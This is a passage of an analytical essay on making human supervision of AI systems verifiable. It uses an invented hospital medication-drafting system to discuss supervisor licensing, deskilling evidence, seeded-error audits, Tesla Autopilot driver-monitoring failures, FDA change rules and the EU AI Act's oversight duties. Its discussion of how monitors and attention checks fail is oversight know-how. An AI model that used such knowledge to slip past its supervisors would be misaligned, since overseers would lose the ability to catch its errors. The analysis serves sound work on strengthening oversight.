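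This makes the supervisor's job easier, but a wrong judgement can still kill somebody. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance on approving and operating these vehicles, therefore regulates the supervisor as well as the vehicle. The vehicle's owner must submit the supervisor's criminal-record certificate and driving records, and the authority approves an operating area only if the owner meets the ordinance's staffing requirements. These records can be used to exclude people with a history of dangerous driving, but they don't show whether someone looking at a camera image will notice a cyclist behind a lorry.

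Workload also matters. FSD's *Future developments* describes a German project on automated buses and says the buses will become economically viable on a large scale only when one person can supervise several vehicles. The project is still studying what qualifications those supervisors need. Someone who supervises one vehicle well may do much worse with five, so a test ought to use the number of vehicles the supervisor will have at work.

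Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to license operators, which can be companies, to deal with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. Licensing a company makes sense for conditions that no individual controls, such as rotas and caseloads. But a company with an excellent record can still put a weak supervisor on the night shift, so a company licence would have to come with tests of individual supervisors.

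The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* covers what doctors should know before they adopt AI, the core training, and how to maintain competence. The society developed it through a formal expert consensus process. A World Economic Forum opinion piece argues that rules should require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override an AI system, not merely to be present. Neither document creates a licence. The AI Act does not create one either, although it requires deployers to assign trained people.

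### What a pass shows

Suppose a regulator introduced a licence for pharmacists who supervise the medication software. To get it, candidates would have to catch at least 36 of the 40 errors seeded in a test.

| Candidate's catch rate under test conditions | Chance of passing at the first attempt | Chance of passing within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | over 99% |
| 90% | 63% | 95% |
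| 80% | 8% | 21% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The last column explains why the NRC makes candidates wait and retrain. With unlimited quick retakes, nearly everyone would pass eventually.

Such a test could reduce harm more than most software improvements that cost the same. If 95% of pharmacists catch 97% of harmful drafts and the other 5% catch only half, about one order in 9,300 does harm. The test would exclude practically all of the weak pharmacists and hardly any of the others, which would lower the rate to about one in 16,700. It would also nearly eliminate the nights when a weak pharmacist is on duty and one order in 1,000 does harm.

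But this assumes that pharmacists work the way they did in the test. A candidate who knows she is being scored will read every draft. If she skips one draft in ten on the ward, her catch rate falls from 97% to 87% even though she has lost no skill, and that is too low to meet the promised limit of one harmful order in 5,000.

A longer examination would help somewhat. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so a short test would have recorded only their better performance. A two-day test could reveal tiredness, but not the boredom that sets in after three quiet months. Candidates also expect errors in an examination, which makes them more suspicious. A hospital should therefore treat the test result as roughly the best performance it can expect, and check pharmacists' attentiveness at work.

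### Losing skill while the licence is valid

A six-year licence makes sense only if the holder's skill lasts that long. It might not when AI does the work that used to keep people in practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths that can become cancerous, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. Afterwards, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the AI, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Doctors found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after. The 6-point drop has a wide margin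 of error, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI, so a lot rests on this one. It has several weaknesses:

- The comparison was not random. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so that particular difference should have raised the detection rate. Other differences between the patients could still have lowered it.
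- The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.
- In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. The doctors may simply have been busier.
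- Advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, were as common in the results after the tool arrived as before.

Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. That would be worse for licensing, because a pharmacist who can no longer spot a missing antibiotic will fail the next test, but one who still can but has stopped looking will look carefully during the test, pass it, and stop again afterwards.

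Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. They added that trials of AI tools compare doctors using AI with doctors working unaided, so if using the tool has weakened the unaided doctors' skills, the trials exaggerate its benefit.

A newer study found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

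| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without it. Any loss might therefore be temporary.

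That is only partly reassuring for the hospital, whose pharmacists will keep using the software every day. The Norwegian study was also small. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the results for the experienced group do not rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%. No doctor did more than 312 colonoscopies with the AI, so the study is weak evidence about a pharmacist who has approved 50,000 drafts.

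Both studies measured how well doctors do without AI. Supervisors need a different skill, which is catching the AI's mistakes while it is running, but the two skills overlap when the AI leaves something out. For example, to notice that a draft omits an antibiotic, a pharmacist has to work out what the patient needs without the software's help.

### Keeping a licence up to date

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, argue that hospitals should preserve both skills and measure them separately. They recommend "AI-off practice", meaning routine work or simulation with the AI disabled. Levartovsky and Kopylov make a similar proposal for trainees in another letter, but warn that current training guidelines rest on little evidence. The World Economic Forum piece compares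 the idea to pilots regularly flying without the autopilot.

Practising without AI seems sensible, though none of the sources tested whether it works or how much practice people need. If less experienced doctors find more polyps with AI, turning it off for practice gives some patients a worse examination. Pharmacists can avoid this by practising on the records of past patients.

Annual simulator tests like those reactor operators take would show whether the practice was working, and would reveal a decline years before a six-year licence expired. But they would miss a change of habit, for the reason Osmani's criticism suggests.

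Licensing is also harder for AI because the system can change faster than the examination. In April 2025 the NRC still listed the 2021 edition of its examination standard as the latest, which is fine for a reactor. But the best AI score on a set of doctoral-level science questions rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% in 2026, according to the World Economic Forum piece. A pharmacist who learned to spot version 3's mistakes may look for the wrong ones in version 5, which makes fewer and subtler errors.

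A regulator could tie a supervisor's licence to a version of the software, just as an operator's licence is tied to one plant. Repeating the whole test for every update would be expensive, but a short test on the new version's typical errors might be enough for minor changes. The company would have to identify those errors before release, which it ought to do anyway. But it shouldn't decide alone which changes are minor. Germany's federal motor transport authority must approve any change to an authorised driverless vehicle before anyone uses it. A similar body could decide when supervisors need retesting.

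An AI supervisor can repeat the entire test overnight whenever it or the system it supervises changes. The expense that makes regulators hesitate to retest human supervisors therefore doesn't justify skipping retests for AI ones.

### A licence for the pharmacist

Here is what a licence for the medication software might look like. **All the requirements are invented.**

| Part of the licence | Requirement |
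|---|---|
| Before the test | A pharmacist's licence, 12 months on the wards and a day's training on the software |
| Knowledge | A written paper on what the software can't see and the errors it tends to make, with a pass mark of 80% |
| Supervising the software | Two six-hour shifts on the real screen, with 440 harmless drafts and 40 seeded errors, including missing drugs; the candidate must catch 36 errors and wrongly reject no more than 35 harmless drafts |
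| Working without it | Correct drugs and doses for 20 past patients, using only their records |
| Scope | This hospital's adult wards, version 3 of the software and the current screen |
| Recent experience | Five reviewing shifts a quarter, or else two shifts beside another licence holder before returning |
| Practice without the software | Three hours a month on past cases |
| New version | A two-hour test on its typical errors, or the full test after a major change |
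| Renewal | The full test every year and a medical check every two years |

The limit on wrong rejections stops candidates from passing by rejecting everything. Errors are still much more common in the test, at one in every 12 drafts, than on the ward, so candidates will probably perform better in the test than they would at work.

The time required looks manageable. If the hospital has 20 licence holders and the software gets four minor updates a year, the annual tests take 40 shifts, the version tests about 27 and the monthly practice 120. Together that is about 6% of the 3,285 shifts a year the hospital needs for reviewing. Most of that time goes on practice without the software, which also has the least evidence behind it. The hospital could start with this amount and reduce it if the annual results hold up.

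The licence mainly covers the supervisor's competence. It doesn't ensure that laboratory results will reach her screen on a given day, or give her any authority. Rejecting a draft is easy in an examination room, but on the ward it may mean telephoning a surgeon who is already angry about the last rejection. The hospital itself has to secure both the results and her authority for every shift.

Licensing can make it harder to give pharmacists enough time. If two of the nine pharmacists the hospital needs each day fail the test and it can't find replacements, the other seven would have to review about 48 drafts an hour, over the limit of 40. The hospital should decide in advance which wards will do without the software when that happens, because otherwise a short-staffed manager will be tempted to ignore the limit.

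## Checking after approval that supervision still works

A licence test shows what a pharmacist can do when she knows she is being tested, but the guarantee depends on what she does on an ordinary shift months later. An auditor can check most of the specification from rotas, staff files and software logs, but these don't include the errors she missed, because nobody noticed them. The hospital therefore has to estimate the share of errors it catches in some other way, and every common measure can look reassuring even after supervision has failed.

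| Measure | Reassuring result | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | She rejects few drafts | She approves drafts without reading them |
| Time per decision | She spends a minute on each draft | The draft was open while she was on the telephone |
| Seeded errors | She catches nearly all of them | They look different from real errors |
| Unannounced tests | She calls the backup when the kidney results disappear | Colleagues on the previous shift warned her |
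| Incident reviews | Few patients come to harm | Staff didn't notice the harm or didn't report it |

### Why override rates reveal so little

The *override rate* is the share of drafts that the pharmacist rejects or changes. If e is the share of drafts that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the share of harmless drafts she wrongly rejects, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

When harmful drafts are rare, a pharmacist's override rate mostly measures her false alarms. Suppose one draft in 500 is harmful and she wrongly rejects 5% of the safe ones. If she catches 95% of harmful drafts, her override rate is 5.18%. If she catches only 60%, it is 5.11%, which amounts to one fewer rejection every six shifts. She would need to work for about 20 years at each catch rate before the difference could be told apart from chance.

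A fall from 5% to 1% would be easy to see but hard to interpret, because she may have learned which unusual doses are fine or she may have stopped reading. An auditor can find out more by having specialists re-examine drafts she approved, but this takes a lot of work. To support the safety case's claim of fewer than one harmful order in 5,000 with 95% confidence, specialists would have to examine 15,000 approved orders and find nothing wrong, which would take 1,250 hours at five minutes per order.

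Developers of AI agents have the same difficulty with their approval logs. The share of permission prompts that Claude Code's users reject doesn't show how many dangerous commands they stop. Anthropic learned something about this only by planting dangerous commands, and its testers caught them less often as a session went on. In a log without planted commands, the same decline might have looked like growing, justified trust in the agent.

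Changes in supervision over months of use are even harder to interpret. Someone who has used an agent for a year may let it run without approving each step and interrupt only when it goes wrong. Her approvals would then be almost no evidence of how well she supervises, and a rise in interruptions could mean that she is paying closer attention or that the agent has become worse. A developer who publishes approval and interruption figures should at least separate new users from experienced ones and report how many interruptions prevented an error.

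### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have long had to measure how well screeners spot threats that almost never appear. *Threat image projection* is software that inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. It records whether the screener spots each one and gives her feedback. Many countries require it. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose score falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work.

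The software is supposed to improve detection as well as measure it. Seeing targets more often should make screeners readier to report one, and the feedback should help keep them motivated. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) cites research supporting both ideas and concludes that the method still serves its purpose. But the study itself measured how realistic the images look, so it doesn't show that airports with the software find more real weapons.

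Riz à Porta and colleagues studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected items. They asked 51 screeners there to rate a sample of 600 images. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 24% showed an item in an implausible position, such as one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They also found that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these faults. The share was 65% for trays of loose items and 8% for bags.

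Screeners who learn to recognise such images may start to look for badly inserted pictures instead of weapons. If they caught all of the faulty 34%, they would need to catch only 82% of the realistic ones to reach 88% overall. The distortion is probably smaller than this, because the raters had an hour's introduction to the faults and plenty of time. When asked for a general impression, they called only 14% of the images artificial.

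In the medication software, drafting an antibiotic for a patient who has no infection would be like putting a gun on a purse, and pharmacists would soon recognise such drafts as tests. It would be better to alter one detail in a complicated record. The hospital could also occasionally ask pharmacists to guess which drafts are tests, and it would need new ones if they guess well.

### Nine misses in 60

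Suppose the hospital has 20 licensed pharmacists and shows each one 60 seeded errors a quarter, or about three every two shifts. One pharmacist misses nine. If her true catch rate were 95%, she would miss nine or more in only about 0.3% of quarters, so she is almost certainly below the 95% the company originally claimed. But the current safety case needs only 90%, and the evidence that she falls below that level is much weaker.

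| True catch rate | Chance of missing nine or more out of 60 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 14% |
| 85% | 56% |
| 80% | 87% |

It is reasonable to look more closely at a pharmacist's work after nine misses, but they are a poor reason to discipline her. Even if all 20 pharmacists had a true catch rate of 95%, the hospital would have about a 20% chance of flagging at least one of them over a year of quarterly results. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If all nine misses involve doses for patients with weak kidneys, she has one gap in her knowledge, which an afternoon's training might fix.

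The results are more precise for the hospital as a whole. Because the hospital wants to know only about its own 20 pharmacists and has tested them all, it doesn't have to allow for the luck of which 20 were picked, as a company testing 20 to learn about pharmacists in general would. If they work similar hours, their 1,200 results a quarter give the hospital's average catch rate to within about two percentage points. If they catch roughly 1,100 errors or more, the hospital can claim with 95% confidence that it meets the required 90%, and if they catch 1,060 or fewer, it has almost certainly fallen short. Between those numbers, it makes sense to seed more errors the next month and lower the caseload in the meantime.

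Seeding also raises the catch rate it is meant to measure. Sixty seeds a quarter make harmful drafts about four times as common, so a sensible pharmacist becomes more suspicious. In the earlier signal-detection example, her catch rate on the ward would rise from 57% to 73%. That is good for patients, but the guarantee then depends partly on seeding, so the hospital can't stop seeding after a good year and assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

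### Getting the errors out again

A screener who misses a fake gun projected onto an X-ray image endangers nobody, because the gun doesn't exist. But if a pharmacist approves an overdose order planted as a test, it looks exactly like a real order, so something has to stop it before it reaches a nurse.

The safest design keeps seeded drafts out of the ordering system. The pharmacist sees the altered draft on her screen, but her approval goes only to a separate test record. The software then tells her the draft was a test and shows her the genuine one, which she reviews as usual. If she rejects the seeded draft, the software has to tell her immediately, before she calls a doctor about an order the doctor never saw. Urgent orders should be exempt from seeding, because even a short delay could matter.

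The hospital seeds 4,800 errors a year, and at a 90% catch rate its pharmacists would approve about 480 of them. The safety case allows 146 harmful orders a year, and the number already expected leaves room for only about one more every five years. The barrier can therefore fail for at most about one in 2,400 approved seeds before the test itself pushes the total over the limit. Seeded drafts must also be blocked when the network fails, and the company should test that before the first one goes live.

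Staff should know that the hospital seeds errors, how often, and what happens to the scores, but not which drafts are seeded. After a low score, the hospital could first seed a second batch of errors and check whether the first batch was unusually hard or the ward unusually busy. If the pharmacist also scores low on the second batch, she retrains and stops supervising the software until she passes a test. As in the licence test, the hospital has to score wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

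An auditor shouldn't rely entirely on seeds that the hospital chose, since the hospital may choose easy ones to keep its certificate. The auditor could supply a fifth of the seeds and compare their catch rate with that of the hospital's own. Unannounced tests can cover what seeds don't, such as whether a pharmacist stops work when the kidney results vanish from her screen. Someone else would have to check every order during the test.

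### Drivers who pass the attention check

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested drivers by planting failures in a simulator. In every automated trial, the car steered without warning towards a motorcyclist and would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver hadn't intervened. The 24 drivers knew that the automation could fail, and each trial lasted under two minutes. A commuter whose car has driven without failing for six months is unlikely to be as alert. Nobody can safely plant such a failure in a car on a public road, so carmakers check whether the driver appears attentive and hope that an attentive driver will catch the car's mistakes.

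Tesla's Autopilot shows how much those two things can differ. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. The US car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the car hit a vehicle, person or object ahead of it in 211 of them, and that 14 people died in those 211 crashes.

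For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for over ten seconds in 19 of those. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Yet the drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention.

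The sample includes only crashes, so it can't show what share of all Autopilot drivers were inattentive, but it shows that a driver could pass the check without supervising. NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers and its extensive capabilities, which encouraged confidence in the system. The agency also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and switched its own steering off when the driver persisted, whereas the competing systems it tested let drivers make corrections. Drivers in the simulator study complained about similar resistance, which seems self-defeating in a system that depends on drivers intervening.

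Incident counts were unreliable too. Tesla's cars send crash data over the mobile network, but the company mostly receives it when an airbag or similar device has deployed. NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police, and it found Autopilot crashes missing from Tesla's data. A hospital that investigates only deaths and transfers to intensive care would miss other incidents in the same way.

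### Did the recall work?

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla accepted in its filing that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and it issued a software update meant to strengthen them. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,007,492 cars as remedied by January 2026, almost 99% of those recalled. This figure shows that the cars have the new software but not whether drivers watch the road, so it is weaker evidence of a fix than it would be for a faulty airbag.

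In April 2024, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's recall remedy worked, because of crashes after the update and the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall. The hospital could make a similar mistake if it blocked unread approvals but let any ward manager switch the block off.

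Doubts about such safeguards have continued. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a congressman's letter about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had tested the safeguards with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses. The videos don't show how common the problem is, but his question is a good one for any audit, because a monitor that works on cooperative drivers may not work on those who want to defeat it.

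Ford has had the same problem as Tesla. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes in which Fords using the BlueCruise assistance system hit stopped vehicles. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away. The board found that the driver monitoring had missed glances away from the road (KVIA, 2026). It also criticised manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes involving partly automated cars and the lack of federal requirements to record data (NTSB, 2026). It recommended better driver monitoring, data recording and automatic crash notification. Without the recording and notification, it would be hard to tell whether better monitoring had worked.

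### Europe approves first and keeps watching

US carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards, whereas in Europe an authority must approve a vehicle system in advance. UN Regulation 171 sets international requirements, including driver monitoring, for systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla's documents covered more than 400 requirements under Regulation 171 and exemptions through Article 39, an EU procedure for new technology that existing rules don't fit.

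RDW explains that drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over at once. Sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether her hands are available. If she seems inattentive, the car warns her, and if she continues to seem inattentive, she temporarily can't switch the system on. This is stricter than only checking for a hand on the wheel, but a driver can have her eyes on the road while thinking about something else.

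After approval, RDW began requiring Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a parliamentary discussion in June, says that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres with no "relevant incidents". Even if that means no serious crashes, it shows only, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once per 8 million kilometres. Fatal crashes on European roads are already far rarer than that, so the figure can't show whether the system makes them more or less common.

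The cars also averaged only 600 kilometres each. Most of these drivers were still getting used to the system and would hardly have begun to grow careless, as drivers do after it has worked well for months. The figures for the second year may look different, so monthly reports are useful, provided that RDW compares drivers by how long they have had the system.

Outsiders can't check much of this. In its letter *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asks RDW to publish its evidence and describe how the car decides that the driver's hands are "available". RDW says that manufacturers' commercially sensitive information limits what it can release. RDW has also made its safety claim more modest, from calling the system safer than other driver assistance systems in April to calling it "at least as safe" after the June discussion.

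EU countries will vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system throughout the bloc. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given. France had objected to the system's speed settings and driver monitoring, but now supports authorisation.

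Tesla won that support by tightening the driver monitoring, letting drivers set the car to at most 10% over the speed limit, down from 50%, and renaming the system Tesla Assisted Driving. All three changes should improve supervision, but regulators still need new data because the early Dutch results come from drivers who had weaker monitoring and a more misleading product name. France has asked for closer monitoring of the system on its roads.

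### Which changes should reopen a certificate

A certificate that lapsed after every small update would be useless, and one that survived every update would be worse. The guidance that the FDA issued on 29 May 2026 gives makers of medical devices a procedure for deciding how much human-factors evidence to submit. It asks up to four questions:

- **A.** Is this a change to a device that the FDA has already authorised? If so, go to B. If it is a new device, go to C. (A company can also go to B if its new device has a similar interface to one it already sells and it wants to reuse that evidence.)
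- **B.** Does the change affect the user interface, the intended users, uses or environments, the training or the labelling? If not, the device is in Category 1, and the company submits a conclusion and a short summary. Otherwise, go to C.
- **C.** Does the change add a critical task or affect an existing one? For a new device, are there any critical tasks? If not, the device is in Category 2, and the company explains why. Otherwise, go to D.
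- **D.** Considering how complex the interface is, its history and the existing safeguards, should the company submit a new validation test? If not, it is again in Category 2 and gives its reasons. If so, it is in Category 3 and submits a full report with the test results.

The FDA illustrates the difference with an implanted drug pump. A larger reservoir changes the labelling and software but doesn't affect how a doctor programs the dose, so it belongs in Category 2. Replacing the doctor's monochrome programming screen with a colour touchscreen belongs in Category 3, because the interface is complex, people have made errors with it before, and the change affects critical tasks.

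Question D leaves the most room for judgement, and the company answers it before the FDA does. A company that doesn't want to pay for another trial can argue that its safeguards are adequate, although the FDA can disagree when it reviews the submission.

Here is how the procedure might treat changes to the medication software. **The changes are invented, and the categories are a reading of the guidance rather than FDA decisions.**

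| Change | Result under the FDA's questions | What the guarantee needs |
|---|---|---|
| The waiting list shows 50 drafts instead of 20 | Category 2 | A written explanation |
| The kidney results move to a second tab | Category 3 | A new trial with the new screen |
| A children's ward starts using the software | Category 3 | A separate trial with children's pharmacists |
| A new AI model drafts the orders, with the same screen | Category 1 | A test with the new model's typical errors |
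| The hospital raises the caseload from 40 to 60 drafts an hour | Probably no submission | A trial at 60, or no guarantee above 40 |

The procedure works well for the first three changes. It fails on the new model because question B covers only the screen, the people and the setting, and none of them has changed. For a supervised system, the procedure needs another question about whether the change affects which errors the supervisor has to catch or how often they appear. If it does, the company should go on to question C, where spotting an overdose is clearly a critical task.

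The FDA's procedure governs only what a company submits. Officials confirmed that the category doesn't lower the standard for testing. Companies still have to validate their changes and keep the records, so a careful company would test the new model anyway.

The procedure does not cover changes to the caseload, because the hospital makes them, not the manufacturer. The certificate has to cover them, for example by requiring the hospital to tell the certifying body before it raises the limit. The software could also enforce the limit by refusing to send more than 40 drafts an hour, so that nobody has to rely on a busy manager to report herself.

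Retesting needn't always be expensive. When a new model arrives, the hospital could try it on two wards while the others keep the old version, and plant 200 errors typical of the new model in the drafts on those two wards. If pharmacists generally catch only 80% of such errors, the chance that they would catch 90% or more in the test is less than 1 in 1,000. A second pharmacist would have to check the drafts on the two wards until the test is finished.

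Some of the worst failures will happen without any change that a company or hospital could report. The software, the screen and the staff stay the same, but the pharmacists gradually stop checking. The certificate therefore needs a trigger based on results as well as on changes. If the quarterly catch rate falls clearly below 90%, the guarantee lapses on the day the hospital learns of it, even if nobody can explain why.

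## Dividing legal responsibility between the maker and the organisation that supervises

If the hospital's catch rate falls below 90%, the guarantee lapses on the day the hospital finds out, but someone must still be held responsible for harm to patients before that day. The company may rightly say in its defence that its software drafted no more harmful orders than it had promised, and the hospital may also rightly say that it bought a certified product and had licensed pharmacists check every draft.

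A company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, but at that point no hospital has chosen the pharmacists who will supervise it, drawn up their rota or decided how many drafts an hour they will review. A certifying body can examine the screen and the instructions, but it has to assume that the supervision will be adequate.

### How the AI Act splits the job

Under Article 14(3) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, the provider can secure human oversight by building measures into the system where technically feasible, by identifying measures suitable for the deployer to carry out, or by doing both. In the medication software, a block on sending more than 40 drafts an hour would be a built-in measure. The hospital would be responsible for having a second pharmacist ready to take over within ten minutes.

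In both cases the company has to identify the measure before the sale, so it can't just say that supervision is the customer's responsibility. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the paragraph into questions for providers: whether the measures left to the deployer are appropriate and feasible, whether the instructions explain how to carry them out, and whether the two sides can refine them as new risks emerge. A measure isn't feasible, for example, if the instructions assume nine reviewing pharmacists a day and most customers can spare four.

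The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the company and the authorities. Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and resources.

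It is unclear how much the law requires of the deployer. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the deployer's only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people, and the general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly include setting up complex oversight arrangements. So a limit of 40 drafts an hour in the company's manual might bind the hospital or might only be advice. Enforcing the limit in the software would avoid this question.

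Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure the catch rate. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that organisations cite an organisation chart as proof that they have assigned competent overseers.

The company still has duties when the hospital runs the oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the provider has to design for whatever kind of oversight turns out to be necessary. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes further, stating that the measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A company can't guarantee the competence of another organisation's staff, but it could lock the software for anyone who hasn't passed the supervision test.

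Article 14 also requires oversight by "natural persons", so an AI reviewer can't provide it alone, even when it catches far more than people do, as Anthropic's did.

The article's only number is in Article 14(5), which covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks catch more false matches. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If they work independently, both accept 4% of them. If the second reviewer copies the first reviewer's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise, both accept 12%.

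The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the people a mistake would harm most may get a weaker check.

### Later dates and a long grace period

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, did not change the wording of Article 14 but postponed the article's duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which probably include the medication software. The regulation cites late standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities as reasons for the delay.

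Some products will be exempt for longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Union explains that one lawful sale before that date exempts later copies of the same model. If the company sells version 3 to a single hospital in July 2028, it can keep selling version 3 to others for years. The exemption seems to cover the hospitals' duties as well. For systems intended for public authorities, it ends on 2 August 2030, and lawyers may have to settle whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

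A grace period that depends on the design makes sense for a toaster but fits a supervised system badly, because the hospital could double the caseload and halve the catch rate without changing the design.

The amendment may also move part of the provider's duty into product-safety law. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI in regulated products, provided that the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. Medical-device law might therefore replace the rules in Article 14 on how the company designs for oversight, while the hospital would still have to assign competent people under Article 26, which is outside that range. Somebody would need to check that the requirements in both laws are based on a pharmacist with the same abilities.

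Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The hospital's stronger duty to assign trained overseers comes from Article 26.

### The draft European standard

A company that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to comply with EU law. The candidate for human oversight is prEN 18229-3:2026. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft for comment on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is free, but DIN charges at least €105.20 for the full draft.

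The headings cover many of the right subjects. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of what would have to be settled under each heading for the medication software.

| Heading in the draft | Question for the medication software |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How long does the pharmacist have before a nurse gives the drug? |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | What replaces the pharmacist if an order goes straight to an automatic pump? |
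| Overload and conflict | What happens to the 41st draft in an hour? |
| Limitations on residual risk | How much harm may the company leave for pharmacists to prevent? |
| Testing for automation bias | Who has to take part in the test, and how many errors must they see? |

The clause on "Limitations on residual risk", in the draft's section on oversight measures that deployers implement, may matter most. A strict limit there could prevent a company from selling dangerous software and relying on its customers to catch the mistakes. This clause and the one on testing for automation bias each take up less than a page, so neither can be nearly as detailed as the FDA's guidance on human-factors tests.

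The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) uses a similar division and argues that irreversible actions need intervention in real time, through confirmation prompts and, where possible, an undo function. To prevent a bottleneck, it suggests holding only the doubtful action and whatever depends on it. A questionable antibiotic order could then wait for the pharmacist while the patient's painkiller order went ahead.

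For biometric identification, the draft has headings on preventing matches from being accepted without review and on keeping reviewers independent, where the earlier example showed a threefold difference.

BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* is intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A hospital could learn from it but isn't its main reader. Until the final version is published, companies have only non-binding advice, such as the guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025).

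### Does a duty to supervise protect anyone?

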